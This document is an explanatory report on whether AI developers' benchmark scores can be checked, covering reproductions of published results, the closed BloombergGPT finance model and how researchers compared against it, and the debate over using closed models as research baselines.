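Epoch AI checked whether developers exaggerate their GPQA Diamond scores by comparing the reported scores with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
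| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

*Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed.*

No difference is larger than one standard error of Epoch AI's score, which ranges from 2.0 to 3.2 points. This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weaker evidence against small ones, because Epoch AI's statistical test would flag only gaps of at least 4 to 6 points or so. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may gain a little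 by choosing settings that suit their models, but seven scores are too few to show it.

GPQA Diamond is also easy to check, because the questions are public, the test needs no scaffold, and any customer can rerun it. A developer who exaggerated a score would run a high risk of getting caught, so the good record may not extend to benchmarks that are private or need complex software.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

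An earlier GPQA Diamond score did not match Epoch AI's measurement. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of 3 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's average. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once, variation between runs on the same questions would give its score a standard error of at most 3.4 points. Epoch AI's average would vary by less than 1 point, so the gap is nearly three standard errors.

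Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. That explanation is plausible for a model of that time, since Epoch AI notes that prompts usually have little effect on how modern reasoning models do on simple benchmarks, but that this was not always so. An outsider could have tried other prompts until one gave 65%, which would have shown that the model could reach the score, but not how Anthropic had obtained it.

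### When the tested model is not the released one

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder. After o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported. Even with only 200 problems, that gap would be about four standard errors.

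OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. The set of problems had also changed between the two tests.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was also a different model from the preview tested in December, and that customers could not get as much computing power as the preview had used. The preview had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with low compute and 88% with high compute. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it failed to return 7 of 100 answers, but even if all seven had been right, it would have scored only 60%. OpenAI also said that the preview's training data had included 75%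 of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may have raised its score.

Outsiders can't determine how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the model, the computing power or the problems. OpenAI never released the preview, and only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can run problems that other developers and independent researchers can't. The 2025 scores also come from a flawed version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

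The Llama 4 Maverick case was easier to resolve because Meta released the model's weights. Meta had entered a customised version in LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had optimised this version for human preference and should have made that clearer. The entry's name included "Experimental", but Meta did not say that the results came from a different version than the downloadable one, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In response, LMArena added the downloadable version and released more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons for public review.

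### Official scores and government tests

The US government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI published results for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models (CAISI, 2026). One of the tests was ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees examples of a pattern and has to produce the right grid for a new input. On this test, CAISI's scores for two closed models were lower than ARC Prize's official scores.

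| Model | CAISI | ARC Prize | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 85% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | About 69% | About 6 points |

CAISI notes that it averages scores across tasks, which differs from the official method. The method matters because some tasks have more than one test grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 29% of tasks have two and 3% have three. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the score is an average over all the grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the description published with the data, requires every grid in a task to be correct for the task to count as solved.

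A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model gets 85% of grids right, and its success on one grid does not depend on another, the share of tasks it solves completely is:

0.68 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.85² + 0.03 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.81

Scoring whole tasks would therefore lower GPT-5.5's result by about 4 points. The same calculation lowers Opus 4.6's result from 69% to 62%. These estimated drops are close to the observed gaps but probably too large, since a model that solves one grid in a task is likely to solve the others. CAISI also does not say whether it gave partial credit for a task. Partial credit would make the drop smaller or remove it.

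Chance could also explain some of the difference. The semi-private set used for these scores has 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize (2025), and its testing policy is to use a single run. A score of 79% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 5 points. A 6-point gap for one model is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the tests.

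The two models are about 16 points apart in both sets of results, but comparing a score from one set with a score from the other can mislead. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, which is 17 points below CAISI's own score for Opus 4.6 but 23 points below ARC Prize's score for the same model.

CAISI also rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower overall than its developer did. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so the disagreement was mainly about which benchmarks to include. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 scored 90% and 91% on GPQA Diamond, but 44% and 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

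A developer can publish accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by leaving out tests on which the model does badly. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't select them based on the results. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI much as they would a developer. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token limit.

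Developers can also help a tester get better results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt recommended by the Chinese developer Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. The match supported the published scores and made it less likely that CAISI's set-up had a serious fault.

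### What outsiders can check

A successful reproduction is more informative than a failed one. If an outsider gets the published score from the public model, the developer's claim is credible even if the original settings are unknown. If the outsider gets a lower score, the developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may not have found the right settings.

| Possible reason for a gap | Can an outsider check it through the API? |
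|---|---|
| Prompt, temperature, reasoning effort or scaffold | Yes, by changing one at a time, if the API allows it; the settings the developer used may remain unknown |
| Chance | Yes, for the outsider's own result, by repeating the test |
| Missing questions | Only if the developer lists them |
| Several runs, with only the best one published | No; this needs the developer's records |
| A different or unreleased model | No; a large gap can only raise suspicion |
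| A private test | No, unless its owner runs it or shares the questions |

Outsiders may also lack the access that official testers have. CAISI tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. A customer who repeated the cybersecurity tests on the public versions could therefore get lower scores.

Special access does not make an evaluator fully independent. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

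Checking a score can also be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to run Astra once through ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games at maximum effort in the standard set-up, and an outsider who wanted to measure the variation between runs would have to pay that several times.

Developers could resolve many of these disputes by publishing their settings and the graded answers from every run. Epoch AI does this for many of its own tests, in logs that show each exchange with the model and how Epoch scored the answer. ARC Prize publishes model outputs and individual scores for its public tasks. With these records, a reader could see which questions the developer had left out and recalculate the score under a different grading rule without paying to run the model again.

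## How can anything be compared with a model that outsiders cannot run?

Anyone who pays for access to a model's API can rerun a benchmark to check the developer's score. BloombergGPT, the finance model that Bloomberg described in March 2023, never had a public API, so all its known scores come from Bloomberg's paper, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). Researchers who wanted to compare their models with it could leave it out, copy its scores from the paper, build a similar model, or estimate what it would have scored on their own tests.

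### What Bloomberg built and tested

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, wanted to know whether a model trained on a mixture of financial and general text would do better on financial tasks without losing its general abilities. It assembled 363 billion tokens of English financial documents dated from 2007 to 2022, a collection it calls FinPile, and added 345 billion tokens of public text. It then trained a model with about 50 billion weights for 53 days. FinPile is private, but about 82% of it is web pages that Bloomberg collected, and only about 1.4% is Bloomberg's own news and analysis.

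Wu and colleagues tested the model on five public financial datasets and twelve internal ones. They ran three open-weight models on the same questions: GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B (unrelated to Bloomberg). For most tasks, each prompt began with 5 or 20 worked examples.

| Public task | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA (questions about earnings reports) | 43.41 | 30.06 | 27.88 | 36.31 |
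| FiQA (sentiment towards a named company or topic) | 75.07 | 50.59 | 51.60 | 53.12 |
| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment of news sentences) | 51.07 | 44.64 | 48.67 | 50.25 |
| Headlines about gold | 82.20 | 73.22 | 79.41 | 76.51 |
| Named entity recognition | 60.82 | 60.98 | 57.49 | 55.56 |
| Average | 62.51 | 51.90 | 53.01 | 54.35 |

*ConvFinQA scores are accuracy and the others are F1, all out of 100.*

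BloombergGPT's average was about 8 points above that of BLOOM-176B, which has more than three times as many weights. More than half of that lead comes from FiQA, where the gap was 22 points. On Financial PhraseBank, the gap was less than one point.

The lead was much larger on the five internal sentiment tasks, where BloombergGPT averaged 62.47 and the next best model, OPT-66B, averaged 35.76. But some of the other models' scores are suspiciously low. On news about companies, the other three models scored between 14 and 21, while picking one of the three labels at random would score at least 33. They may have given the same label to almost every story, perhaps because the prompt did not explain the task. Outsiders can't try a clearer prompt, because the test data are private. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that FinPile probably contains the texts of these tests, though without the labels.

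The other seven internal tasks tested named entity recognition, and BLOOM-176B averaged 64.8 on them, slightly ahead of BloombergGPT's 62.6. When the models had to give each company's stock ticker instead, BloombergGPT led with 64.8, ahead of OPT-66B with 58.8.

Bloomberg itself used scores from models it had not run. For the general tests, it copied GPT-3's scores from earlier papers, citing "lack of availability", and it also copied one set of scores for Google's PaLM. Its tables group the GPT-3 scores separately, so readers can see which scores came from the same set-up, and its win rates count only the models it ran. The financial tables contain no GPT-3 scores, although OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 at the time and Bloomberg could probably have run at least the public tests.

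### Why Bloomberg did not release the model

Wu and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot fully evaluate a model that is not public. They kept BloombergGPT private partly because someone could use a model trained on so many press releases, articles and filings to produce convincing imitations of them. They also wanted to protect FinPile, the model's training data, because Bloomberg's business depends on selling access to data it has gathered over decades, and attackers can extract long passages of training text from a model's weights. Wu and colleagues thought it too risky to give even selected researchers access, because the model might leak.

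The risk to FinPile is a good reason to withhold the weights but a weaker reason to refuse an API, because an API would have kept the weights on Bloomberg's machines. Users might still have extracted some text by sending many prompts, but Bloomberg could have limited the number of requests. The risk to FinPile also doesn't explain why Bloomberg did not publish its test splits, the lists of which items from the public datasets it used for testing. Without these lists, outsiders can't be sure they are testing their own models on the same questions.

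### Copying the published scores

Shah and Chava left BloombergGPT out of their 2023 study, which avoided a doubtful comparison but meant they could not say whether a model built for finance would beat ChatGPT. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, copied BloombergGPT's scores and set them beside their own results for OpenAI's models. They followed Bloomberg's published set-up where they could, for instance by using 20 examples for named entity recognition.

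| Task | GPT-4, run by Li and colleagues | BloombergGPT, copied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 86 | 51 | 35 |
| ConvFinQA | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33 |
| FiQA | 88.1 | 75.1 | 13 |
| Headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 4 |
| Named entity recognition | 56.7 | 60.8 | −4 |

The ConvFinQA comparison is the most reliable, because both teams used the same public questions and the gap is very large. The PhraseBank gap is also large, at 35 points, but the dataset has several versions. GPT-4 scored 86 on the version that includes sentences on which annotators disagreed and 97 on the version with only unanimous labels, so using a different version can change a score by 11 points, which is still much less than the gap.

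The two 4-point gaps are too small to support a ranking. The named entity test has only 98 items, and if each counted as one question, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points. Differences in prompts add uncertainty. So the copied scores are good evidence that GPT-4 was better at some of these tasks, but they don't show which model was better at finding names.

They don't explain GPT-4's lead either. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models did better because they were larger, but OpenAI has not disclosed their size. OpenAI had also tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, while Bloomberg listed further tuning of BloombergGPT as future work.

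*PIXIU* (2023), which introduces a family of open finance models called FinMA, makes a less even comparison. It reports that FinMA-30B beat BloombergGPT by 37 points on PhraseBank, but FinMA had trained on examples from the same dataset, while BloombergGPT had only five examples in its prompt. Most of the gap may therefore come from training for the task, which Shah and Chava's RoBERTa models also had.

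*PIXIU* also introduced FLARE, a collection of public finance tests. Its developers could not get Bloomberg's test sets, so they built sets with the same number of items and the same distribution of data. That makes the tests similar, but the questions may differ. Two years later, *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) described the FLARE samples as "aligned" with Bloomberg's and said researchers could therefore test open models under comparable settings.

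Copying scores can also introduce errors. *PIXIU* swaps the ConvFinQA scores of GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B. A reader can catch this by checking Bloomberg's paper, but nobody outside Bloomberg could detect an error in the original BloombergGPT scores.

Some papers draw broad conclusions from the published scores. *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024) describes BloombergGPT's results as far behind those of other models, including some much smaller ones. The scores don't show whether BloombergGPT would still be behind if it had been trained for the task in the same way as models like FinMA.

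### Building an open substitute

Other researchers built finance models that anyone could test. In *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that BloombergGPT was closed, expensive to train and likely to go out of date as markets changed. Their project, FinGPT, collects financial text from at least 34 online sources and uses it to adapt existing open models.

Liu and colleagues estimate that training BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million, based on 650,000 GPU hours at Amazon's price of $4.10 an hour. Adapting an existing model with FinGPT can cost as little as $262. But Bloomberg paid to train a model from scratch, while FinGPT's users start from one that someone else has already paid to train.

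An open substitute can help answer Bloomberg's original question of whether financial text improves a model. It can't show what BloombergGPT could do, because it has different training data and usually a different design. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad, 2023) describes one such substitute, FinPythia. The researchers made it by training Pythia, a general open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights, on another 24 billion tokens of financial news and company filings.

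Xie and colleagues could run the model before and after this training on the same tests. Its average score on four FLARE tasks rose from about 51 to 55. It improved on three of them, but its FiQA score fell from 61 to 53. This comparison tests the value of financial text more directly than Bloomberg's comparison with BLOOM or OPT, because those models also differed from BloombergGPT in size and general training data.

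### Calibrating through shared reference models

FinPythia, a 7-billion-weight model, scored 64.43 on Financial PhraseBank, compared with a published 51.07 for BloombergGPT, which is seven times its size. Xie and colleagues mark Bloomberg's scores as not comparable because the prompts and data splits differed. For named entity recognition, they also gave their models 5 examples, where Bloomberg had used 20. OPT-7B, a general model that they ran in the same way, scored 65.77 on PhraseBank without any extra financial training, which is another reason for caution about the comparison.

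To see how much the set-up mattered, Xie and colleagues ran two public models, GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B, on FLARE. Bloomberg had tested both models and published their scores. If the set-ups were equivalent, each model should have scored about the same on FLARE as in Bloomberg's tests.

| Task | GPT-NeoX, Bloomberg | GPT-NeoX, FLARE | Change | OPT-66B, Bloomberg | OPT-66B, FLARE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
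| Financial PhraseBank | 44.64 | 46.75 | +2.11 | 48.67 | 40.00 | −8.67 |
| FiQA | 50.59 | 73.86 | +23.27 | 51.60 | 37.36 | −14.24 |
| Headlines | 73.22 | 62.62 | −10.60 | 79.41 | 61.36 | −18.05 |
| Named entity recognition | 60.98 | 47.03 | −13.95 | 57.49 | 52.24 | −5.25 |
| Average | 57.36 | 57.57 | +0.21 | 59.29 | 47.74 | −11.55 |

Xie and colleagues write that these results suggest Bloomberg's scores are "inflated" compared with FLARE, but call the comparison inconclusive. Six of the eight scores are lower on FLARE, but GPT-NeoX's average hardly changed, and its FiQA score rose by 23 points. OPT-66B went from 2 points ahead of GPT-NeoX on average in Bloomberg's set-up to 10 points behind it on FLARE.

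These figures can't show that Bloomberg favoured its own model, though the word "inflated" may suggest it. Two of Bloomberg's choices probably raised every model's scores. It picked the number of examples that gave the best average across the models, and for classification tasks it reported each model's best result from three scoring methods. These choices may not have helped BloombergGPT more than BLOOM or OPT, but they matter when someone compares BloombergGPT's published scores with those of a model tested without them.

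Chance may explain much of the variation between the two set-ups. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues tested the smallest of their Pythia models ten times with different random seeds, and its F1 scores had standard deviations of 10 to 16 points, depending on the task. That experiment drew its worked examples from a pool of only 50, so the results for GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B may be more stable. Still, a 5-point change between two set-ups is not a precise measure of their difference.

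### What the correction would give

Xie and colleagues did not calculate corrected scores for BloombergGPT, but a reader can. The simplest method assumes that moving to FLARE would change its score by as much as it changed the reference model's:

estimated score = BloombergGPT's published score + (reference model on FLARE − reference model at Bloomberg)

On PhraseBank, GPT-NeoX gives 51.07 + (46.75 − 44.64), or about 53.2. OPT-66B gives 51.07 + (40.00 − 48.67), or 42.4.

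| Task | FinPythia on FLARE | BloombergGPT, published | BloombergGPT, corrected with GPT-NeoX | BloombergGPT, corrected with OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 64.4 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| FiQA | 53.0 | 75.1 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Headlines | 54.1 | 82.2 | 71.6 | 64.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 48.4 | 60.8 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Average | 55.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 55.7 |

*The FinPythia average is the mean of the four scores shown; Xie and colleagues give 54.83.*

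The overall result depends on the choice of reference model. With GPT-NeoX, BloombergGPT is more than 12 points ahead of FinPythia on average, and with OPT-66B it is less than 1 point ahead. A reader could scale the scores in proportion instead of adding the difference. With OPT-66B, that puts BloombergGPT at 54.2, slightly behind FinPythia. With GPT-NeoX, it gives an impossible FiQA score of 110 out of 100.

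Some single-task comparisons are more consistent. With either reference model, FinPythia stays ahead on PhraseBank, and BloombergGPT stays ahead on FiQA and the headlines. On named entity recognition, which model leads depends on the correction used. Scores can vary enough between runs that even the consistent results are only moderate evidence.

BLOOM-176B could serve as a third reference model, since its weights are public and Bloomberg tested it too. Repeating each test would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. But the method would still rely on the assumption that BloombergGPT responds to a new prompt as the reference models do, and GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B respond very differently from each other.

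The FiQA result also casts some doubt on Bloomberg's headline average. GPT-NeoX scored 73.86 on FLARE's version of the task, close to BloombergGPT's 75.07 on Bloomberg's version. GPT-NeoX could evidently score much higher than the 50.59 that Bloomberg measured, at least on similar questions. BloombergGPT might have improved on FLARE's version as well, so this doesn't show that its lead over GPT-NeoX was false. But FiQA accounted for more than half of BloombergGPT's average lead over BLOOM-176B, and a different prompt might have made that lead much smaller or larger.

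### How newer benchmarks treat BloombergGPT

Recent finance papers still mention BloombergGPT, mostly as historical background. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as a proprietary model that reported good performance. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reprints Bloomberg's results tables. *FinLoRA* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes the model in a table of training costs but not in the table of test scores.

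That test table shows how far other models have advanced. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.82 on PhraseBank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.68 before fine-tuning and 0.92 after it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning, which covered all their task categories, cost about $15.50. BloombergGPT's 0.51 came from a different set-up, but the gaps are so large that it would be hard to call the 2023 model a serious competitor on this task.

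*FIRE* (2026), a newer finance benchmark, tests 12 models. Two are open finance models, Dianjin-R1 and XuanYuan-FinX1, and the rest are general models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. BloombergGPT is not included. The results can therefore show how general models compare with open finance models, but not with private ones built inside banks or data companies.

A model that outsiders cannot test may also keep a reputation that newer evidence would have changed. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) states that BloombergGPT proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks. Bloomberg's paper showed only that BloombergGPT beat three general models from 2022 on most of the tasks Bloomberg chose. Within months, GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five public tasks, though two of those comparisons are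 weak evidence.

### What Bloomberg uses now

Bloomberg does not appear to have published a successor to BloombergGPT. Its AI work has moved to ASKB, a conversational assistant for the Bloomberg Terminal, the company's subscription service for financial professionals. In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*, Wayne Barlow, who heads Terminal products, said BloombergGPT "was a research model" that none of the company's products use. ASKB combines commercial and open-weight models (also reported in The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*) with smaller ones that Bloomberg builds itself. In October, Bloomberg (2026) announced a coding assistant called BQuant Assistant.

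ASKB is more accessible than BloombergGPT was, because clients can try it with their own questions. But outsiders have even fewer scores for comparing it with other models. Barlow told A-Team Insight that Bloomberg checks each new model against internal targets, but the company publishes neither the targets nor the results.

ASKB is also a poor reference point for other studies because different parts of the system may use different models, and Bloomberg can replace any of them. BloombergGPT's published scores at least come from one fixed model.

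### Restricted versions of public models

Some leading general models are also missing from public comparisons. Most researchers can't test Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, but unlike BloombergGPT, it shares its underlying model with a public model, Claude Fable 5.2.

An outsider can therefore test Fable and use the result as an estimate for Mythos. This should work well for questions that don't trigger Fable's safeguards, such as most financial sentiment tasks. It requires fewer assumptions than correcting BloombergGPT's scores with OPT-66B, because the tester measures what Anthropic says is the same model. It works badly for cybersecurity and biology, where the safeguards can change or block Fable's answers. Mythos differs most from Fable on these subjects, and a comparison on them would matter most to the organisations that can use Mythos.

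The estimate also depends on Anthropic's description being correct. A researcher could test the description by sending both versions the same harmless prompts and checking whether the answers differ, but this requires access to Mythos.

Models that a company never releases in any form are harder to compare with others. OpenAI's o3 preview is a partial exception, because ARC Prize scored it on a set of puzzles, and outsiders can compare other models with those scores if they use the same questions and rules. The released o3 is a different model, so it is a poor substitute for the preview on any other test.

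## Should closed models be used in research comparisons, and on what terms?

Researchers can only estimate how BloombergGPT would score on their tests, but anyone who pays can test ChatGPT or Claude and add the result to a paper. Reviewers often ask researchers to compare their systems with models like these. Some researchers think reviewers shouldn't, because outsiders know too little about a closed model to learn much from scoring higher or lower than it.

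### The case against closed baselines

A baseline is an existing model that researchers compare with a new one. A month after GPT-4's release, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) proposed a rule for reviewers of research on language processing: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." Researchers could still test closed models under this rule, but reviewers could not require it.

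Suppose a model trained with a team's new method beats GPT-4 by three points. To credit the method, the team would need to know that OpenAI doesn't already use something similar, rule out differences in size, data or luck, and show that neither model had trained on the test questions. OpenAI has not published enough for any of this. GPT-4's score shows only that some combination of current methods and data can reach it.

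Closed models also cause problems for other kinds of research. A new benchmark may be usable only once, because the developer could train on the questions that testers send. When a study exposes bias, the developer may patch the reported outputs without fixing the cause. Rogers gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which added gender and identity terms to prompts at random to make the pictures look more diverse. This would not have changed the model's own tendencies.

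Rogers also defines "open" strictly. A model must be downloadable, run offline and come with documentation of its training data. "Reasonably reproducible" means that someone with enough computing power could train it again. Most of today's open-weight models would probably fail, since Mozilla found no full data recipe in any of the sixteen notable releases it examined. Applied literally, the rule would stop reviewers from demanding comparisons with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek, just as it would with GPT-4.

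### The case for including them

Closed models account for about 80% of model use, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and then quickly catch up. A study without closed models therefore omits most of what people use, and often the strongest system available. This omission matters little to someone testing a new training method, but a bank choosing a tool to classify news needs to know whether a commercial service would do better.

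A product can also be worth studying in its own right. Someone who wants to know how chatbots affect students has to study the chatbots that students use, even though their system prompts are hidden. Rogers accepts this, despite claiming in the same article that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary and recommends studies of their users and of documented harms.

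Researchers use both open and closed models. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, compares more than 250 publications that needed access to a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models. These numbers reflect how the team chose its sample, not how common each practice is, but they show that the choice of model depends on the research question.

### Three obstacles

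Michaelov and colleagues set out which questions a closed model can answer. They identify three obstacles.

The first is the versioning problem. A result is informative about later use only if the same name still leads to the same system. A provider could reduce this problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period, and assuring them that it will do both. Several providers sell dated snapshots, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that met all three conditions.

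The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't tell whether the language model or the software around it produced a result. For instance, a model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one. Providers could solve this by offering the model alone, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers control all the surrounding software.

The last problem is information restriction. Many tests need more than the text a model writes. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model understands what could serve as a pillow. The researcher uses a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something, and compares the probability of "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with that of "water", which would not. If a closed model returns only the word "clothes", the researcher can't compare those two probabilities.

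Asking the model which ending makes more sense changes the test, because the model has to answer a question about language. Earlier research suggests that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which are often closed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that gives the probabilities of words the tester chooses.

Their verdicts for each research goal are:

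| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if someone solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if someone solves the versioning and credit assignment problems | Yes |
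| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The "yes" for evaluating open-weight models applies only if researchers run the weights themselves or know exactly how someone else runs them. The same model often gives different answers on different hosts, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that commercial hosting of open-weight models resolves the versioning problem.

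### Applying the framework to three claims

Results from a closed model can support the claim that some model can do a task. ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.893 on Shah and Chava's sentiment test in spring 2023, and later changes to the service don't alter that result. The claim that it did so without having trained on labelled examples is weaker, because the labelled data had been public for years. A mathematical proof raises fewer such doubts, because readers can check the proof itself, wherever the idea came from.

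The next claim is that one model beats another, as fine-tuned RoBERTa-base beat ChatGPT on Shah and Chava's central-bank task. This is a sound comparison of one trained model with one service, tested with one prompt in one month. It does not establish that small fine-tuned models beat large generative ones in general, and GPT-5 has since scored slightly higher than RoBERTa-base did. A 2023 test of an open generative model would have been no better a guide to models released later, so this limit does not come from ChatGPT being closed.

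The claim that A wins because of its training data is much harder to support. GPT-4 scored far higher than BloombergGPT on questions about earnings reports, but outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from its undisclosed training data. Downloadable weights would not settle this either. Researchers need to vary the data and keep everything else the same, as Xie and colleagues did when they tested Pythia before and after training it on financial text. Michaelov and colleagues suggest Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM for this kind of work, whose developers publish the data, the training code and copies of the model from different stages of training.

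### Is "only in principle" too strict?

Suppose a tester sends 500 questions to a closed model over one week in November, and it answers 400 correctly. The tester could make three claims of increasing strength:

1. The service answered 400 of these 500 questions correctly that week.
2. The service would have answered about 80% of similar questions correctly that week.
3. The model answers about 80% of such questions correctly.

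The table allows the first claim, which only records what happened. It rules out the third in practice, because the model may change and the software around it may have contributed to the score. The second claim falls between them because it has a margin of error, from about 76.5% to 83.5%, but is not a prediction about December.

The versioning problem barely weakens this second claim. If the provider changed the model on Wednesday, 80% would still be a fair estimate of what customers got over the week, provided the tester had spread the questions evenly across it. Credit assignment is not a problem either, because hidden prompts, filters and substitute models are all part of the product. Contamination still matters, because the model may do worse on similar questions it has not seen. The tester therefore has to use new questions or limit the claim to the 500 old ones.

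Michaelov and colleagues come close to accepting dated comparisons of closed models. They limit their analysis to research whose conclusions extend to future behaviour "to some degree", and they write that solving the versioning problem would make it possible to evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products. Attaching a date to a claim avoids most of that problem. The qualifier "only in principle" is therefore too strict for a dated score of a named product, but reasonable for a claim that readers are meant to rely on a year later.

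Even claims about how a closed model will perform in later tests sometimes hold up. Epoch AI got GPQA Diamond scores close to those several developers reported for closed models, but its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not close to Anthropic's. Researchers can measure how well one test of a closed model predicts the next, and the result will differ between benchmarks.

### Rules for reviewers and researchers

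ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has adopted a milder version of Rogers's rule. It tells reviewers in its guidelines that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". It cites test contamination and the general lack of information about closed models as reasons. Authors can report a reviewer who ignores the rule.

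A paper would still have to include closed models if it claims to beat every available system, but not if it claims only to improve on an open model. Researchers may include them in the second case too, although ACL's ethics policy encourages those who need language models to use open and ethically sourced ones.

Michaelov and colleagues want stricter rules. They advise reviewers to treat unjustified conclusions from closed models as valid grounds for rejection, and they offer a checklist that conferences could require. The checklist covers whether a paper's claims extend beyond the systems and dates tested, whether readers can use an identical system, and whether the paper gives enough information about the model to support its claims. Apart from ACL Rolling Review's guidance, they knew of no policy on studying closed models at any research venue.

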